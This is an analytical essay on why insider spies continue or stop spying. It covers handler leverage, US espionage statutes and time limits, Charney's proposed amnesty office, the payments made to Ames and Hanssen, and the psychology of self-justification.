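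Engelsberg Ideas notes that the bonds a recruit forms during a long courtship can carry over into the spying. A volunteer has no old friendship with his handler to keep him loyal, but he had his own reason to begin, and the handler can keep serving it. Recruits who agreed only under pressure are probably the most likely to slip away. Roy Rhodes, the Army sergeant whom the Soviets trapped in Moscow, broke off contact after going home, which seems to be what the 1989 manual warned of.

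### Where leverage is weak

Handlers cannot denounce a spy whose name they don't know. Hanssen hid his identity from the Russians, so they could not go to his house and had to rely on letters and payments to keep him working. They could still have passed his documents to the FBI, which might have traced them to him.

Leverage is also of little use once a spy has lost his access, because he cannot deliver papers he cannot reach. A handler can still push him to find another sensitive job or recruit another insider. Walker recruited his friend and relatives without that pressure.

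When a foreign service collapses, its demands may stop, but the danger to the spy can grow. A working service protects its sources because it needs them. After East Germany disappeared, its former officers no longer had that reason to keep quiet, and one of them identified Jeffrey Carney to the Americans. When the Soviet Union ended, by contrast, a Russian service took over from the KGB, and Ames went on spying for it.

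Some spies stop even while the service still wants them. Burkett mentions the number who "burn out, break down, or simply decide they cannot continue", particularly in dangerous places. Others stop producing, or make so many mistakes that their handlers have to suspend contact for everyone's safety. Burkett gives no count, and he is describing foreigners who spy for the CIA, which may let spies leave more easily than the KGB did. But handlers also know the spies who never get caught, so his remark suggests that giving up is more common than arrests alone imply.

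## Fear of exposure and the lack of a safe way to confess

A spy who quits no longer has to meet his handler's demands, but he can still go to prison for what he has already delivered if a defector exposes him. Robert Lipka had passed nothing for about 22 years when the FBI arrested him.

Quitting makes a spy only somewhat safer, so a spy who fears exposure may see little point in it. He may see even less point in confessing, which could send him to prison at once.

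### What the law threatens

The main American provision is the U.S. Code's *Gathering or delivering defense information to aid foreign government*, usually called section 794. It applies to anyone who passes defense information to a foreign government with reason to believe this will injure the United States or help the other country. The penalty, even for an attempt, is death or any prison term up to life. The court must also order the spy to forfeit whatever he earned from spying.

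Since 1994, U.S. courts have been able to impose the death penalty for peacetime spying in only two kinds of cases. In the first, the spy's information let a foreign power identify someone working for the United States, who died as a result. In the second, the information directly concerned nuclear weapons, military satellites, early warning systems, war plans, codes, communications intelligence or another major part of the country's defenses.

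A lesser offense under section 793 of the U.S. Code, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, carries at most ten years in prison. Prosecutors can charge it without showing that anything reached a foreign government.

Neither section guarantees a lower penalty for a spy who stops or turns himself in. A judge could be lenient, since section 794 allows short sentences as well as long ones, but the spy would have to confess before learning his sentence.

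### How long prosecutors can wait

Prosecutors must bring charges for most federal crimes within five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statute of Limitation in Federal Criminal Cases*. In 1950 Congress allowed ten years for espionage offenses under sections 793 and 794, but a note in the U.S. Code (2020) shows that it left out capital offenses. The U.S. Code's *Capital offenses* (2024) sets no time limit for any offense punishable by death.

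A spy who sold codes, or whose information got a source killed, can face charges for the rest of his life. A spy who passed only lesser secrets can probably escape prosecution by stopping and waiting, because the ten-year limit on bringing charges runs separately from each violation. If he continues, he can always be charged for a recent delivery. The limit gives spies a reason to quit, but the list of secrets that can carry the death penalty is broad enough that many could not count on it.

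Joseph Helmich, another spy who had stopped long before his arrest, challenged the rule that espionage, as a crime punishable by death, had no time limit for prosecution. A grand jury indicted him in July 1981, and three of the four counts concerned acts no later than 1963. He argued that because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1972 against death penalty laws like the one then covering espionage, his offense was no longer punishable by death and the ordinary five-year limit should protect him.

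Judge Black disagreed. In *Opinion and Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Indictment*, she concluded that Congress had meant to allow unlimited time to prosecute very serious crimes, whether or not a court could actually impose the death penalty. Helmich also complained that the government had considered him a target as early as 1964, and that after 17 years he could not find witnesses or work out where he had been on a given day. Black replied that he had to show actual harm to his defense. She would not presume harm from the delay alone, because a spy could then take refuge in the country he had served and come home twenty years later, safe from prosecution.

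The judge ruled in Helmich's case before Congress narrowed the death penalty for espionage in 1994. A spy whose deliveries are not among those now punishable by death would have a better argument than Helmich had, but he would be making it after his arrest.

### When another offense adds little to the penalty

The economist George Stigler observed in 1970 that if a thief will lose his hand for stealing five dollars, he may as well steal five thousand. Stigler used the term marginal deterrence for the effect of the extra punishment that a worse crime brings. Without that extra punishment, the law may discourage the first offense but gives the offender no reason to stop there.

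Espionage law comes close to punishing a single sale as severely as years of spying. William Kampiles received 40 years for selling one satellite manual. Earl Pitts, who had worked for Moscow for several years, received nearly 30. The two men gave away different things, so the comparison is loose, but a spy who knew of both cases would have little reason to expect leniency for stopping after one sale.

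The law still gives a spy who has sold only minor documents good reason not to sell the name of a source, since doing so could expose him to the death penalty and remove the time limit on prosecution. This deterrent is weakest for those who have already done the most harm. Once Aldrich Ames had given the KGB his list of CIA sources, he could hardly make his legal position worse.

However, a spy has to fear the likelihood of punishment as well as the maximum sentence. Each further delivery may add little to his sentence but still raise the chance that he will have to serve it.

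### Weighing silence against confession

Suppose a spy runs a 4% risk each year of being caught for what he has already done, whether or not he is still spying. He has a 96% chance of getting through each year, so his chance of getting through 20 years is 0.96 to the twentieth power, or 44%. That leaves a 56% chance of capture. If capture means 25 years in prison, his expected time in prison is 56% of 25 years, or about 14 years. Confessing today would reduce that expected time only if it brought a sentence of less than 14 years.

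Suppose continuing to spy adds another 2% a year to his chance of capture. Over 20 years, his chance of capture rises to 71%, and his expected time in prison to just under 18 years. Quitting today would therefore reduce his expected time in prison by less than four years.

Quitting this year instead of next would reduce his expected time in prison by much less, under three months, partly because the risk from another year of spying sometimes only brings forward an arrest that would have come anyway. A spy who decides every January to carry on for one more year adds little to his expected prison time with each decision, but 20 of them add nearly four years.

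These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much of the danger comes from past acts. The second row of the table uses the risks from the earlier examples instead. Each entry is the expected number of years in prison over a 20-year period, again assuming a 25-year sentence.

| Yearly chance of capture | Quits now | Spies one more year, then quits | Spies for all 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
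| 6% while spying, 4% after quitting | 14.0 | 14.2 | 17.7 |
| 10% while spying, 2% after quitting | 8.3 | 9.7 | 22.0 |

With the second set of risks, quitting saves almost 14 years, and fear alone ought to make spies stop. Nobody has measured either risk, but if Charney is right that exposure nearly always comes from inside the foreign service, the real risks may be closer to the first set, since a spy cannot take back what is in the files. However, a defector is probably more likely to know about a current spy than about one whose file closed years ago.

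The table also suggests that quitting quietly is a more attractive alternative to confession than continued spying is. It ends the spying too, and the spy faces no immediate penalty. With the second set of risks, he should confess only if he expects a sentence of less than about eight years. The safer it is to quit quietly, the more generous an offer has to be to persuade a spy to confess.

### What the calculation leaves out

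A certain sentence of 14 years and a 56% chance of 25 years have the same expected prison time, but many people would not consider them equal, because the gamble includes a 44% chance of no prison at all. In CBS News' *Insider threat expert David Charney on why people spy*, Charney says that most spies who might still face jail after confessing would say, "I'll take my chances."

Delay also matters, because confession brings punishment now and exposure may be many years off. If the spy counts a sentence as 5% less bad for each year before it begins, the first break-even figure falls from 14 years to about nine. Age lowers it further, since a man arrested at 70 is unlikely to live through a 25-year term.

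Guilt can push a spy toward confessing. Robert Hanssen confessed to a priest, and Project Slammer found that some imprisoned spies had wanted to confess but did not know how. The model also leaves out the spy's family, who could make him more or less likely to confess. His wife and children would lose his income and good name if he confessed, but they might suffer more if the FBI arrested him ten years later.

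The model's most serious omission may be the need for proof. It treats exposure as if it always led to prison, but a defector can identify a spy without providing enough evidence to convict him. NOIR quotes an unnamed professional who says most cases "die in the file" for lack of evidence that would stand up in court. It gives the example of Felix Bloch, a State Department official whom the government suspected and dismissed but never charged.

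A spy whose case is too weak to prosecute could supply the missing evidence by confessing. Irvin, a member of NOIR's staff, points out that the spy does not know the case is weak, and that even agreeing to work with the authorities would be an admission of guilt. Irvin calls it a fool's bet to hope that the government will fail to prove its case. But if most cases are never prosecuted, that hope is more reasonable than Irvin suggests.

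### Charney's proposed way out

Charney wants to encourage spies to confess by removing the threat of prison. He proposes a National Office for Intelligence Reconciliation, after which he named his organization. The Association of Former Intelligence Officers published the plan as a separate magazine in August 2014, according to American Thinker's *New Deal for Insider Spies Could Have Prevented Snowden Case* (2014).

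Under the proposal in NOIR's *The Challenges and a New Solution*, the offer would be open only to spies who turned themselves in before the authorities had identified them. Anyone caught in the usual way would face the same trial and long sentence as now. Charney wants those sentences to stay severe. His organization compares them to sheepdogs barking on every side except the open pen, because they would drive spies toward the offer.

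A spy who came forward would lose his job, his clearance and the money he had made, and he would have to pay heavy fines. The government would watch his finances for the rest of his life, and he might need a new identity to protect him from his former handlers. He would have to tell the authorities everything he had given away. American Thinker reports that if he held anything back, the deal would be void and he would go to prison.

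The office would be separate from the CIA and the other agencies, so that the spy's colleagues would not learn why he had gone there. If a spy confessed, the office's staff could use him as a double agent or have him pass false information to his handlers.

Charney expects the office to affect even spies who never visit it. Handlers would find it harder to keep a spy dependent on them if he had somewhere else to go. A handler who feared losing him might demand proof of his loyalty, which would spoil the friendship. Each confession might also help investigators find other spies. In the example above, suppose this raised the yearly risk of exposure from old acts from 4% to 6%. A spy who had already quit would then expect almost 18 years in prison instead of 14, which would make the offer more attractive to him.

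Charney also wants the office to hear about problems that fall short of espionage. An intelligence officer may not report a foreign service's attempt to recruit him, for fear that his managers will think he looked vulnerable or will send him home from a posting he likes. An officer who begins an affair with a foreign source may keep quiet for similar reasons. Officers could report such problems to the office with less risk to their careers. This proposal is more modest than the amnesty and probably easier to defend, since it would reach people before they had committed a crime that carries a life sentence. It would also deprive a foreign service of a secret it could use against them.

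### The dispute over amnesty

Several former intelligence officials attacked the plan in Newsweek (Stein, 2019, *The (Spy) Doctor Is In*). Mike Rochford, a retired FBI spy catcher, called it "totally absurd" and impractical in a democracy based on the rule of law. He believed that anyone who breaks the law should serve the time.

Charney's answer is that his critics think like police officers, who want to catch and punish, when they should put national security first. That means ending the spying early and finding out quickly what the other side knows. NOIR argues that current policy gets the harshest sentence at the cost of both. A spy may work for decades before anyone names him, and once he has a life sentence the government has little left with which to make him talk. (Prosecutors can still bargain with him before the sentence, which weakens the second point.)

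The rule-of-law objection is also weaker than Rochford suggests, because American officials already make such bargains. The government has given immunity to a few people in PERSEREC's espionage database. NOIR's precedent is witness protection, which gave members of the Mafia a safe way to leave and testify. The new element would be a standing promise, made before anyone knows who will claim it.

Kevin Hulbert, a former CIA operations officer, compared the plan to offering serial killers an amnesty for past murders if they agreed to stop. He thought any pardon would be a horribly bad idea for someone like Ames, who earned $4 million while he "effectively murdered 10 CIA assets".

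This objection is central because, as Charney describes the plan, a spy could qualify however much harm he had done. The spies who have caused the most deaths are often those the government most needs to stop. NOIR compares them to hostage-takers and counts it as a good day if the hostage comes out alive, even if the hostage-taker gets away. But the comparison fits badly when the people a spy betrayed are already dead. Ames gave up his long list of sources early in his spying, so an offer that reached him after a year or two of regret would have come too late for many of them, though it could still have prevented almost everything he did afterwards.

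The third critic, a former senior counterintelligence official and friend of Charney's, spoke anonymously. The official said the office would make people more willing to start spying, because they could sell secrets, get rich and then "pull the plug" if things went badly. The official added that Charney's ideas had not undergone rigorous peer review.

The worked example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose someone plans to spy for three years at a 6% yearly risk. If he then quits in silence and runs a 4% yearly risk for the next 17 years, he can expect about 14.6 years in prison. If he can turn himself in to Charney's office at the end of the third year, he risks prison only during those three years, and his expected time in prison falls to about 4.2 years. Confiscation would take away some of the reward, but not money that the spy has spent or hidden well.

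NOIR concedes that the office might weaken deterrence somewhat, but argues that the gains would outweigh this. One rough test is to multiply the number of spies by the average length of their careers. If the office halved the average career, the total years of spying would fall unless the number of people who began spying at least doubled. But this test treats every year as equally harmful, and a spy's first deliveries can do the most damage.

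Charney's account of how spying starts offers a better defense. Someone in the middle of a crisis is unlikely to plan his exit three years ahead, so the offer would do little to tempt him into spying, though he might welcome it once the crisis had passed. The defense does not cover everyone. NOIR also says that psychopathic spies would use the office out of cold self-interest, and such people may consider the offer in the same way when deciding whether to start spying.

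Frank Figliuzzi, a former head of FBI counterintelligence, supported Charney's proposal. He told Stein that he had disliked leniency for a traitor and had tried hard to find flaws in the idea, but that Charney "carefully overcomes virtually all of my objections". He thought the offer would work best with the most serious offenders, such as Ames and Hanssen, who had had misgivings. He also wanted employees to hear more in security briefings about the misery of a spy who cannot get out. Agencies could do this without an amnesty, but a warning that there is no escape might also convince an active spy that he must continue.

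Support for Charney's plan inside government is hard to judge. He says some former FBI officials have told him privately that the idea is pretty good, and that serving officials have to follow the accepted view. That may be true, but someone with an unpopular plan would be likely to think so anyway.

### What happened when governments made similar offers

Anthony Blunt, an art historian who looked after the Queen's pictures, passed secrets to the Soviet Union while working for MI5, the British security service, during the Second World War. He denied it in repeated interviews. In 1964, after an American he had recruited at Cambridge named him, MI5 promised him immunity from prosecution, and he confessed.

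Blunt confessed after he was given the promise, which years of questioning had not got him to do. In other respects he is a poor test of Charney's plan. He had left MI5 in 1945, so the deal did not stop him from stealing its secrets, and he would not have qualified for Charney's offer because MI5 already knew his name. Some of the officers who questioned him afterwards believed he was still holding back. The government kept his secret for 15 years, until Margaret Thatcher named him in Parliament in 1979 and he lost his knighthood. A spy considering a similar offer could conclude that officials may keep a promise about prison, but that he shouldn't rely on them for secrecy.

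In 1981, the US Air Force suspected that Christopher Cooke, a young missile officer, belonged to a larger spy ring, and promised not to prosecute him if he told everything. When it turned out that he had acted alone, the Air Force charged him anyway. Cooke went free only because a military appeals court held the Air Force to its promise. Charney's proposed office would need a guarantee written into law, since few spies would confess on an official's assurance alone.

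Governments have more experience offering leniency to members of price-fixing cartels, which secretly agree to keep prices high, than to spies. In 1978 the US Justice Department began offering leniency to companies that confessed, but officials kept wide discretion over who received it. In 1993 the department made leniency automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, and protected employees who confessed along with it. By the department's account, applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. Other things also changed in those years, including the size of fines, but the rise supports Charney's view that people will not confess unless they know the terms in advance.

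Members of a cartel have a reason to confess quickly, because each knows that another could confess first and leave it to take the punishment. Members of a spy ring, such as John Walker's, might feel the same pressure, but most insider spies work alone. A lone spy's only worry of this kind is that a defector he has never heard of will expose him first. Charney's offer would lapse once the authorities had identified the spy, which gives him some reason to hurry. But if his risk of being identified were 4% a year, he would have a 96% chance of still being able to accept the offer next year, so he could easily put it off.

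### Congress moves the other way

No government is known to have opened an office like the one Charney proposes, and he told CBS News that he had found little interest in it among current officials. In 2025 and 2026, American lawmakers were instead working on the problem that some spies could escape prosecution by staying hidden long enough.

In July 2025 three Republican senators introduced a bill to remove the time limits on prosecuting certain spying offenses. It covers section 794 and the separate offense of acting for a foreign government without telling the attorney general, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to eliminate the period of limitations for certain offenses*. The senators' main example was Manuel Rocha, a former US ambassador who had secretly worked for Cuba and pleaded guilty in 2024. *Lankford, Cornyn, Rounds Introduce SPIES Act to Deter Foreign Espionage*, from Senator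 James Lankford's office, says that time limits restricted the charges for crimes like his, which often stay hidden for decades.

The bill went to the Judiciary Committee. The fiscal 2026 intelligence law, which Congress passed as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), lists no such change among its sections. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated August 5, recommends a later bill whose section 808 would end the time limit for certain espionage offenses.

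The senators expect removing the ten-year limit to deter future spies, and it might. But it would also remove the only reward the law now gives for quitting. Under the limit, a spy who has passed only lesser secrets is safe from prosecution ten years after he stops. If he faces a 4% yearly risk from his old acts, his expected time in prison is about 8.4 years. Without the limit, it is 14 years over the same 20-year period used before. If he spies throughout, he can expect just under 18 years under either rule. The change would therefore cut the expected prison time he avoids by stopping today from about nine years to less than four.

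## Payments and the need for more money

A spy who quits lowers his risk of prison but gives up his pay. If he began because he was in debt, the first payment may clear the debt and leave him free to stop. But if he raises his spending to match his new income, he may need to keep spying, because his salary will not cover the new bills and no lawful second job is likely to pay as well. If he has lied to his family about where the money comes from, he also cannot easily explain why it has run out.

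### Aldrich Ames's debts and spending

In his divorce, Ames agreed to pay his first wife $300 a month for 42 months, or $12,600, and to take on $33,350 in credit card and other debts, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). The total, $45,950, was close to the $50,000 he asked the KGB for in April 1985. He also had new loans from setting up a home with Rosario Casas, a Colombian diplomat he planned to marry. He later told the committee's chairman that his situation had not been truly desperate and that he had overreacted.

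Ames received the $50,000 in cash on May 17. "I figured I was finished," he said of that moment. On June 13 he carried five to seven pounds of CIA messages out of headquarters in plastic bags and gave the Soviets papers that identified more than ten important CIA and FBI sources. By his own account, nobody at the KGB had asked for them or promised him more money. (Victor Cherkashin, by contrast, took credit for coaxing the names out of him.)

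Debt is a poor explanation for this second delivery. Ames had just received enough to pay most of what he owed, and he had had only four weeks to get used to being rich. He said he was still puzzled by what he had done, and spoke of shock and fear, but also of a conviction that "there was as much money as I could ever use". In another interview, which Herbig quotes, he explained why he had wanted money: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure." Someone who wants money for that reason will not be satisfied once his debts are paid.

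Ames came to depend on the money later. The KGB usually gave him $20,000 to $50,000 at a meeting and had paid him more than $1.8 million by May 1989. That averages about $450,000 a year, while his CIA salary was under $70,000. He and Rosario, by then his wife, spent heavily in Rome, where he worked from 1986 to 1989. One colleague knew of telephone bills of $5,000 a month, which would have used up most of his salary. Ames also put at least $950,000 into Swiss bank accounts and paid cash for a Jaguar and a $540,000 house in Arlington, Virginia. He let colleagues believe that the money came from Rosario's family.

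His income from Moscow seems to have fallen sharply after that. The committee estimates that he received about $2.5 million in all, which leaves some $700,000 for the nearly five years before his arrest, or about $150,000 a year. One reason may be that he now collected his pay in Washington from dead drops, which held less cash than the Soviets could hand him in Rome.

In June 1992 Ames wrote to the Russians, "My most immediate need, as I pointed out in March, is money." He had sold a certificate of deposit and some stock to meet his current expenses, and he suggested that the next dead drop could hold up to $100,000. The letter seems to contradict his later claim that he never asked for money after his first request.

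Even then he could have stopped without becoming poor, since he had a salary and owned his house outright. But he and Rosario would have had to live much more modestly. By his account, she begged him to stop when she learned of the spying that summer, but he persuaded her that stopping would put them in danger and leave her mother in Colombia worse off. FBI officials who had listened to the couple's telephone calls thought she encouraged him because she enjoyed the money. Whichever version is true, his family had come to rely on his spying.

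By his own account, John Walker needed the income from spying partly to avoid being caught for it. In an interview that Wilder quotes, he said that "money solves everything", and that he was in prison only because the Soviets had cut off his pay and he could no longer buy his ex-wife's silence. Walker was, however, a practised liar with a reason to blame other people.

### Installments, bonuses and money held in Moscow

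Paying a spy in installments makes it harder for him to leave than paying him all at once. FBI agent Stefan Pluta's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* (2001) lists more than 20 cash payments from the KGB to Robert Hanssen, none larger than $55,000. The packages of cash often also contained the KGB's next questions. In May 1989 the KGB left no money but promised to pay him next time, which gave him a reason to come back.

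The KGB also gave bonuses. Hanssen asked for diamonds as security for his children, and the agency bought him three, worth about $54,000 altogether. He later returned two for cash.

In late 1985 the KGB told Ames that it would pay him $2 million on top of his regular cash and hold the money for him. Ames said this "sealed his cooperation". He had not asked for the money, and he had already betrayed his most valuable sources, so the promise can only have helped to keep him spying.

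In 1989 the KGB sent Ames a statement showing that it had set aside $900,000 for him in Moscow. It is not clear how this sum relates to the earlier $2 million, and Ames had no way to check either figure. The $900,000 was about 13 years' salary. A spy who quits cannot sue for money like this, and the service has little reason to pay someone who no longer supplies secrets. If he thinks he has a one in four chance of collecting the $900,000 if he carries on and no chance if he quits, quitting would cost him $225,000 on average.

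A service that holds back part of a spy's money pays nothing on that part until he collects it, and may never have to pay it if he goes to prison. Earley, Ames's biographer, writes that the Russians always hold back money in Moscow and that they owed Ames around $2 million. From jail, Ames asked Earley to go to Moscow, partly because of this debt, and gave him a letter and a secret word to show that Ames had sent him.

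Hanssen had an account of this kind too. Pluta lists four deposits between 1987 and 1989, totaling $250,000. The KGB told Hanssen that the first was earning 6 to 7% interest. At that rate, the four deposits would have grown to about $500,000 by October 1999, but the KGB's Russian successor told him that year he had about $800,000. It may have made deposits that Pluta does not list, or simply named a larger sum.

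Hanssen did not believe the account was real. In 2000 he told the Russians that the money existed only "in some vague accounting sense" and that he was offended when they pretended otherwise. He added that his own side did the same. Since he didn't expect to receive the money, it cannot have done much to keep him spying.

A spy who stops does not always lose his claim to money from the service. When the Russians paid Jim Nicholson his "pension" while he was in prison, they may have been paying for information about his capture. But another spy who heard about the payments might worry less about losing his savings.

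A spy is also less likely to depend on money that he cannot safely spend. Hanssen told the KGB in November 1985 that he had little use for more than $100,000, because he could not spend or invest it without setting off "drug money" warnings. In 1991 he called a payment of $40,000 "too generous". Ames could explain a new house by pointing to his wife's family. Hanssen planned to say that his diamonds came from his grandmother, but that story would not have explained purchases as large as Ames's.

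### What the payment figures show

PERSEREC has payment information on 50 American offenders who began spying after 1990. Herbig reports that 34 of them (68%) received no money, compared with 35% of those who began before 1980.

Across all three periods, 94 offenders received no payment. The authorities intercepted 46 of them before they could pass any information, so they had no chance to earn anything. Another 24 acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country and did not ask for payment.

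Herbig counts 34 unpaid people since 1990 but does not say how many of them the authorities intercepted. The authorities intercepted 19 people in all, so at least 15 of the unpaid people passed information. Only 16 people are known to have received money. Some of the unpaid were leakers who gave information to the press and would not have expected a fee, so the figures may be different for people who spied for a foreign service.

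Money was a motive for 37 of the 67 people in the recent group, or 55%. Herbig's summary says it was a motive for 28%, but that figure is money's share of all the motives that PERSEREC's coders recorded, and many people had more than one.

| Began spying | Received no payment, where known | Money was the only or main motive | Money was one of the motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 35% | 44% | 60% |
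| 1980–1989 | 60% | 63% | 78% |
| 1990–2015 | 68% | 37% | 55% |

Money was the most common motive for spying in the 1980s, but most of that decade's offenders received no payment, so they could not have come to depend on income from spying.

Only four of the 209 people in the database made a million dollars or more from spying: Ames, Walker, Clyde Conrad and Larry Wu-Tai Chin. Of the 16 people known to have received payment since 1990, 13 made less than $100,000 in total. Few American spies could have depended on the money as heavily as Ames did.

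Smaller sums could still change how people lived. Open sources describe unexplained affluence during the spying in 44 of the 209 cases, and only 78 people are known to have received any money. If most of the 44 were among those 78, around half of the paid offenders were visibly living better. That supports the idea that spending rises with pay, but it doesn't show that they kept spying to maintain that spending.

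### Spies who worked for little or nothing

James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer in Louisiana, started a consulting business in the late 1990s. His only client was Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who was passing information to a Chinese intelligence officer. Kuo paid him between $800 and $1,500 for each paper on military affairs. Fondren had written 30 of them by 2008, so he earned at most $45,000 in about a decade.

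At first, the fees for Fondren's papers were his business's only income. In 2001, he took a government job with a top secret clearance. The Chinese officer pressed Kuo for more sensitive material, and some of Fondren's papers contained classified information. Fondren kept writing for another seven years, although his salary was now much larger than the fees. Financial need is therefore a weak explanation for this period, though he may have liked the extra cash or the attention.

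Kuo offered his other source, the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen, a bigger reward in the future. Meanwhile, he paid for meals and trips to Las Vegas, where he covered Bergersen's gambling. He first asked for unclassified documents and later for classified ones. A hidden FBI camera filmed him putting a bundle of cash into Bergersen's shirt pocket while Bergersen worried aloud about going to jail.

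Bergersen was thinking of retiring, and Kuo had promised to make him a partner in a defense consulting firm in Taiwan. Like the money the KGB held for Ames, the promise gave Bergersen something to lose if he stopped. He also believed his information was going to Taiwan, so he may have thought he was doing less harm than he was.

Other spies continued for years without being paid. Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers spied for Cuba for three decades because they believed in its revolution. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal in New Jersey, took classified documents home from 1979 to 1985 so that an Israeli official could photograph them in his basement. He told the judge who sentenced him that he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States. Herbig found no sign that he took payment at the time, though she mentions hints that someone quietly looked after him later.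 His spying ended when the authorities arrested Jonathan Pollard, who had the same handler, and the handler fled to Israel.

These cases show that a spy can continue for a long time without pay. They also fit Wood and Wiskoff's finding that ideological spies had longer careers. But unpaid spies may last longer partly because they have no unexplained cash to raise suspicion, so the comparison cannot show whether belief is a stronger motive to keep spying than money.

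Money probably matters most to a spy who has received large sums for years and has found a safe way to spend them. Ames was in that position when he wrote to the Russians in 1992, but not when he handed over his sources in June 1985. Fear and the hope of becoming rich may have played a part in that earlier decision. Payments cannot explain why the Myerses kept spying, and they do little to explain why Fondren did once he had a salary again.

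## Self-justification and getting used to wrongdoing

A spy who doesn't need the money still has to live with what he is doing. The largest study of how spies manage this is Project Slammer, in which US government interviewers questioned convicted spies in prison. *Insider Threat Psycho-social Indicator Research*, a summary by MITRE, the research organization that later analyzed the results, reports that psychologists, federal agents and other staff from eight agencies interviewed 45 spies between 1985 and 1998, for an average of 14 hours each. They also questioned 38 relatives, colleagues and other people close to 26 of the spies, so they did not depend entirely on what the prisoners told them.

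### What the imprisoned spies said

The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990), originally secret, contains the team's early findings. At that point the team had studied only men, most of them volunteers.

When an insider began spying, he thought he was special and deserved better than he had. He saw no easier way out of his situation, and he believed that he was "not a bad person". He told himself that others often did the same and that espionage had no victims. He also kept his official job separate from his spying, so that in his mind the spying did not cancel out his good work there.

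He decided that any secrets he could easily get out of the building could not matter much, because the government would have guarded important ones better. Each successful theft therefore gave him another reason to think he was doing no harm.

His first contact with foreign officers made him anxious, though some spies also felt a thrill. Once he knew his handlers and the routine, spying became "much more bearable", and he continued.

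Over time, some of the men had second thoughts. Those who had lost their access to secrets, or wanted to prove themselves, considered offering to work for the US government against their handlers. The interviewers thought these men were negotiating rather than confessing. Others found the work stressful once the glamour had gone and became reluctant to continue. Some of them broke contact or wanted to confess.

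Some spies broke contact, even though the interviewers met only convicted spies, a group that probably includes few quitters. But the interim report does not give the number who broke contact or how long the breaks lasted.

It is also unclear how unusual these attitudes are, since many employees who never spy feel special and underpaid. MITRE's analysts compared the Slammer spies with national averages but still needed funding to collect comparable data on employees presumed to be trustworthy.

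### When remorse comes

According to the Slammer interviewers, spies felt remorse only after their arrest. Even then, they regretted their own stress and the pain they had caused their families, but expressed little regret about harming national security. Charney, by contrast, puts remorse at the fifth of his ten stages, soon after recruitment.

This conflict is partly about what counts as remorse. Charney's stage-five spy worries largely about the danger to himself and his family, and the Slammer interviewers might have called this worry stress. Both accounts include active spies who want to get out and think about confessing.

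The two accounts differ more seriously over the order of the feelings. Charney's spy is euphoric at first and regretful within months, whereas the typical Slammer spy is anxious at first, then more comfortable, and tires of spying only later, if at all.

Individual cases support both versions. Christopher Boyce, the young clerk who told the Senate that he had found only depression in spying, fits Charney's version. Jeffrey Carney, the Air Force linguist who spied for East Germany, fits Slammer's better, although he also endorsed Charney's stages. *Why Spy?* (Wilder, 2017) quotes Carney's memoir, in which he wrote that he soon needed "little prodding" to betray his colleagues and that many years passed before he understood the damage. After his arrest, he said that each time he took secrets out, he felt as if he were slapping his supervisors in the face.

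Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who spied for Israel, still argued in a 1989 letter from jail that he had not spied "against" the United States. In 1998 he told a reporter that nothing could justify what he had done. Both times he wanted to be released, so neither statement is a reliable guide to what he felt.

Charney spent far longer with each of his three spies than the Slammer team did with each of theirs, but the Slammer team interviewed many more, so its account probably fits more spies. But nearly all of this evidence comes from people who already knew their spying had ended in prison. Letters that spies wrote to their handlers while still spying would be better evidence if they were frank, but a spy has good reason to hide his regrets from his handler.

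### The double life

Spies may also differ in how much guilt they can feel. Wilder, who groups them by personality, writes that psychopaths feel little guilt and that narcissists blame other people for whatever goes wrong. Those she calls immature can feel real guilt, but often only in hindsight, because they act on impulse. If Wilder is right, some spies need no excuse to carry on.

Wilder argues that a person who passes secrets to an enemy takes on a second identity, which he must hide from almost everyone he knows. Some people find this exciting and others find it draining. A companion article, *Why Spy Now?* (Wilder, 2017), adds that spies with psychopathic traits may enjoy the contrast between a dull office, where nobody suspects them, and a secret life online with admirers. A spy like that would lose the more enjoyable part of his life if he quit.

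Wilder warns that case studies like hers risk hindsight bias. She judged the spies' personalities knowing what they had done, and almost any odd behavior can look like a symptom once a person has been convicted of espionage.

Interviews and case studies also cannot show whether the first act changed these people or they had always found it easy to excuse themselves. Experiments can separate these explanations on a small scale. If researchers choose at random who takes a first step, and those people then behave differently from the rest, existing differences in character are unlikely to be the reason.

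### Small first requests

Handlers often begin with a small request, and psychologists have tested whether this works on ordinary people. For *Compliance without Pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked to send five or six men to their homes for two hours to list all the women's household products. Among 36 women who had answered eight questions about soap three days earlier, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of the 36 women who had received no earlier call.

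The experiment also included women who had agreed to answer the soap questions but never had to, and 33% of them said yes to the visit. Among women who had only heard about the organization, 28% did. Doing the small favor seemed to matter more than knowing the caller.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked residents to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. Even signing a petition about keeping California beautiful made people more willing to take the large sign, so the first request did not have to resemble the second.

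A common explanation is that people judge what they are like partly by what they do. After helping a stranger once, a person starts to think of himself as helpful. Similarly, an employee who hands over an internal telephone directory might start to think of himself as someone who shares things with foreigners.

The effect is probably much smaller than these numbers suggest, and nobody has reproduced one as large. The soap experiment had only 36 women in each group, so the true difference could have been from about 9 to 52 percentage points. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a direct repetition of the original study in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and by 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

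The self-image explanation also works poorly for spies who are paid from the start. Nelson Drummond, the Navy clerk in London, could explain his first favor by the payment, without changing how he saw himself.

### Coming to believe in what one has done

According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people who feel uncomfortable about acting against their beliefs may relieve the discomfort by changing those beliefs. A loyal employee who has sold a secret cannot undo the sale, but he can decide that the secret was harmless or that his employer deserved it.

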